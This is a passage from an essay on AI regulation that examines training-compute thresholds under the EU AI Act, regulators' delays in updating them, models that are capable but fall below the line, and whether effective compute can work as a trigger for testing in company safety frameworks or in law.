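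Erben and colleagues recommended raising the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because an agency can evaluate only a limited number, and they thought the lower limit would cover older models that probably posed no systemic risk. By Epoch AI's estimates, the higher limit would exclude GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. Erben and colleagues also suggested that society may adapt to a capability over time, so a once-risky model may no longer need special oversight.

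That recommendation looks less safe now that Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. Unless that figure leaves out compute that the law would include, a limit of 10²⁶ would miss most of a leading developer's recent models. California's current definition has the same problem. A limit of 10²⁵ would catch more of these models, but perhaps not all.

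Another proposal in the study was to set the limit at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a run as large as the trend predicts for late 2026 exists, the limit should be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The limit would therefore depend on what the biggest developers disclose. A company could keep it low for competitors by not disclosing a larger run, or raise it by announcing a much larger one.

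The Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act, but has been slow to decide. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal list of priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

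Delay in updating compute limits has some benefit for developers, who plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. A limit that changed with every new efficiency estimate would be less predictable, and it might not be more accurate, because those estimates vary so widely.

### Capable models under the line

A compute limit can miss a model that performs as well as one it covers. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, and DeepSeek used about 3.4 × 10²⁴ to train DeepSeek-V3, so only Meta's model is over the EU's threshold. Yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. DeepSeek then turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 18 percent more compute, which left R1 under the threshold as well.

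Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. R1's additional training changed what the model could do but used well below a third, so a different company could have done it and still avoided most duties.

Sanderson and colleagues also tested whether developers can keep improving their models without more compute. They trained small GPT-2-style models at two sizes, with and without several newer methods. The methods they expected to work at any scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. Other methods made the smaller models worse than the baseline and only caught up with it as size increased. A limit on compute would therefore hold back progress from the second group of methods more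 than from the first. The experiments were too small to show how much progress a developer could make under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers may also change their behavior to stay under a limit. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training and another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data that it keeps private, the total is over the EU's limit. Publishing the data would bring the total under the limit, but competitors could then use the data too. Erben and colleagues warned more generally that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count.

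The limit still has uses despite these weaknesses. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, when benchmark scores do not yet exist, and the EU requires them to do so. An auditor can check the compute used without learning everything about a model's design. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute limit mostly spares small companies. Erben and colleagues found that alternative measures did worse on these criteria.

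Missing a model with a compute threshold is less serious if regulators can act later. The AI Act lets them designate such a model, and a scientific panel may alert them to systemic risks. However, the panel dates only from June 2026, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had earlier postponed work on more detailed designation criteria. Designation is a weak backup until the Commission uses it regularly.

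In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a much stricter system, in which governments would ban training above a certain amount of compute to prevent catastrophically dangerous models. Failing to stop such a model would be far more serious under this system, because developers can easily copy a trained model and governments could hardly verify that every copy was gone. Suppose a government set the limit at a tenth of the compute that such a model would need. That margin would last about two years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and less than seven months if it improved 60-fold. Barnett concludes that the limit would have to fall over time and that governments would probably also need to restrict some AI research.

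### Effective compute as a trigger for tests

A limit measured in effective compute seems to solve the problem of drift, because effective compute includes efficiency gains as well as FLOP. Two AI companies adopted such limits in 2023 to decide when to retest their models.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute meant roughly the compute that a model would have needed without later improvements in training methods. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold trigger and applied it to automated tests in areas relevant to risk. It described effective compute as a measure based on scaling trends that reflects both FLOP and better algorithms. The revision also added a second trigger, six months of accumulated improvements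 from fine-tuning and similar methods.

OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred, but it gave no formula for effective compute. The April 2025 version replaced this trigger with a list of situations, such as the release of a new frontier model or the use of an agent that substantially advances what AI can do.

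The *International AI Safety Report 2026* implies that effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, which means it doubles every two to four months and quadruples every five to seven. A company that misjudged its efficiency by a factor of two would therefore run a test two to four months early or late. Testing late could be more serious than testing early, which wastes some money, but Anthropic's time limits reduced the risk of a late test.

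The definition could cause a larger failure if a company inferred effective compute from pretraining loss. The gains from reinforcement learning that separated OpenAI's o1 from GPT-4o would then not have triggered a test. Anthropic's later tests in specific areas of risk avoid this particular problem, as does OpenAI's list of situations.

### Could a law use effective compute?

A company can measure effective compute with its own models, test text and reference algorithm, but a law has to apply one definition to companies that use different methods and have reasons to dispute the result. For example, the effective compute of the developer in the LSTM comparison grows by a factor of 7.1 a year relative to an LSTM and 4.1 relative to a dense Transformer. If a law set the limit at 100 times the effective compute of the developer's first model, the developer would reach it after 2.3 years measured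 against the LSTM and 3.3 years measured against the Transformer.

Legislators could remove that ambiguity by writing one reference algorithm and one test text into the law. A regulator would train the reference algorithm at several scales, plot its loss against compute, and read off how much compute the algorithm would need to match a new model's loss. But each loss would then correspond to exactly one amount of effective compute, so the law would in practice limit loss, with the weaknesses that Kaplan described. It would also be harder to apply before training than a FLOP limit, because a developer can plan a model's training FLOP exactly but only forecast its loss.

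The advice to use effective compute for forecasting but not regulation is therefore sound for a legal limit that carries fines. It is too broad if it also rules out company triggers, where one organization does all the measuring and a false alarm leads only to an extra test. For limits in ordinary FLOP, the 2024 essay on GPT-3 predicted revisions every year or two, while Erben and colleagues suggested reviews twice a year. In the six months between those reviews, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 42 percent if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and by 68 percent if it improves 10-fold. Both figures exceed the EU's margin for counting errors.
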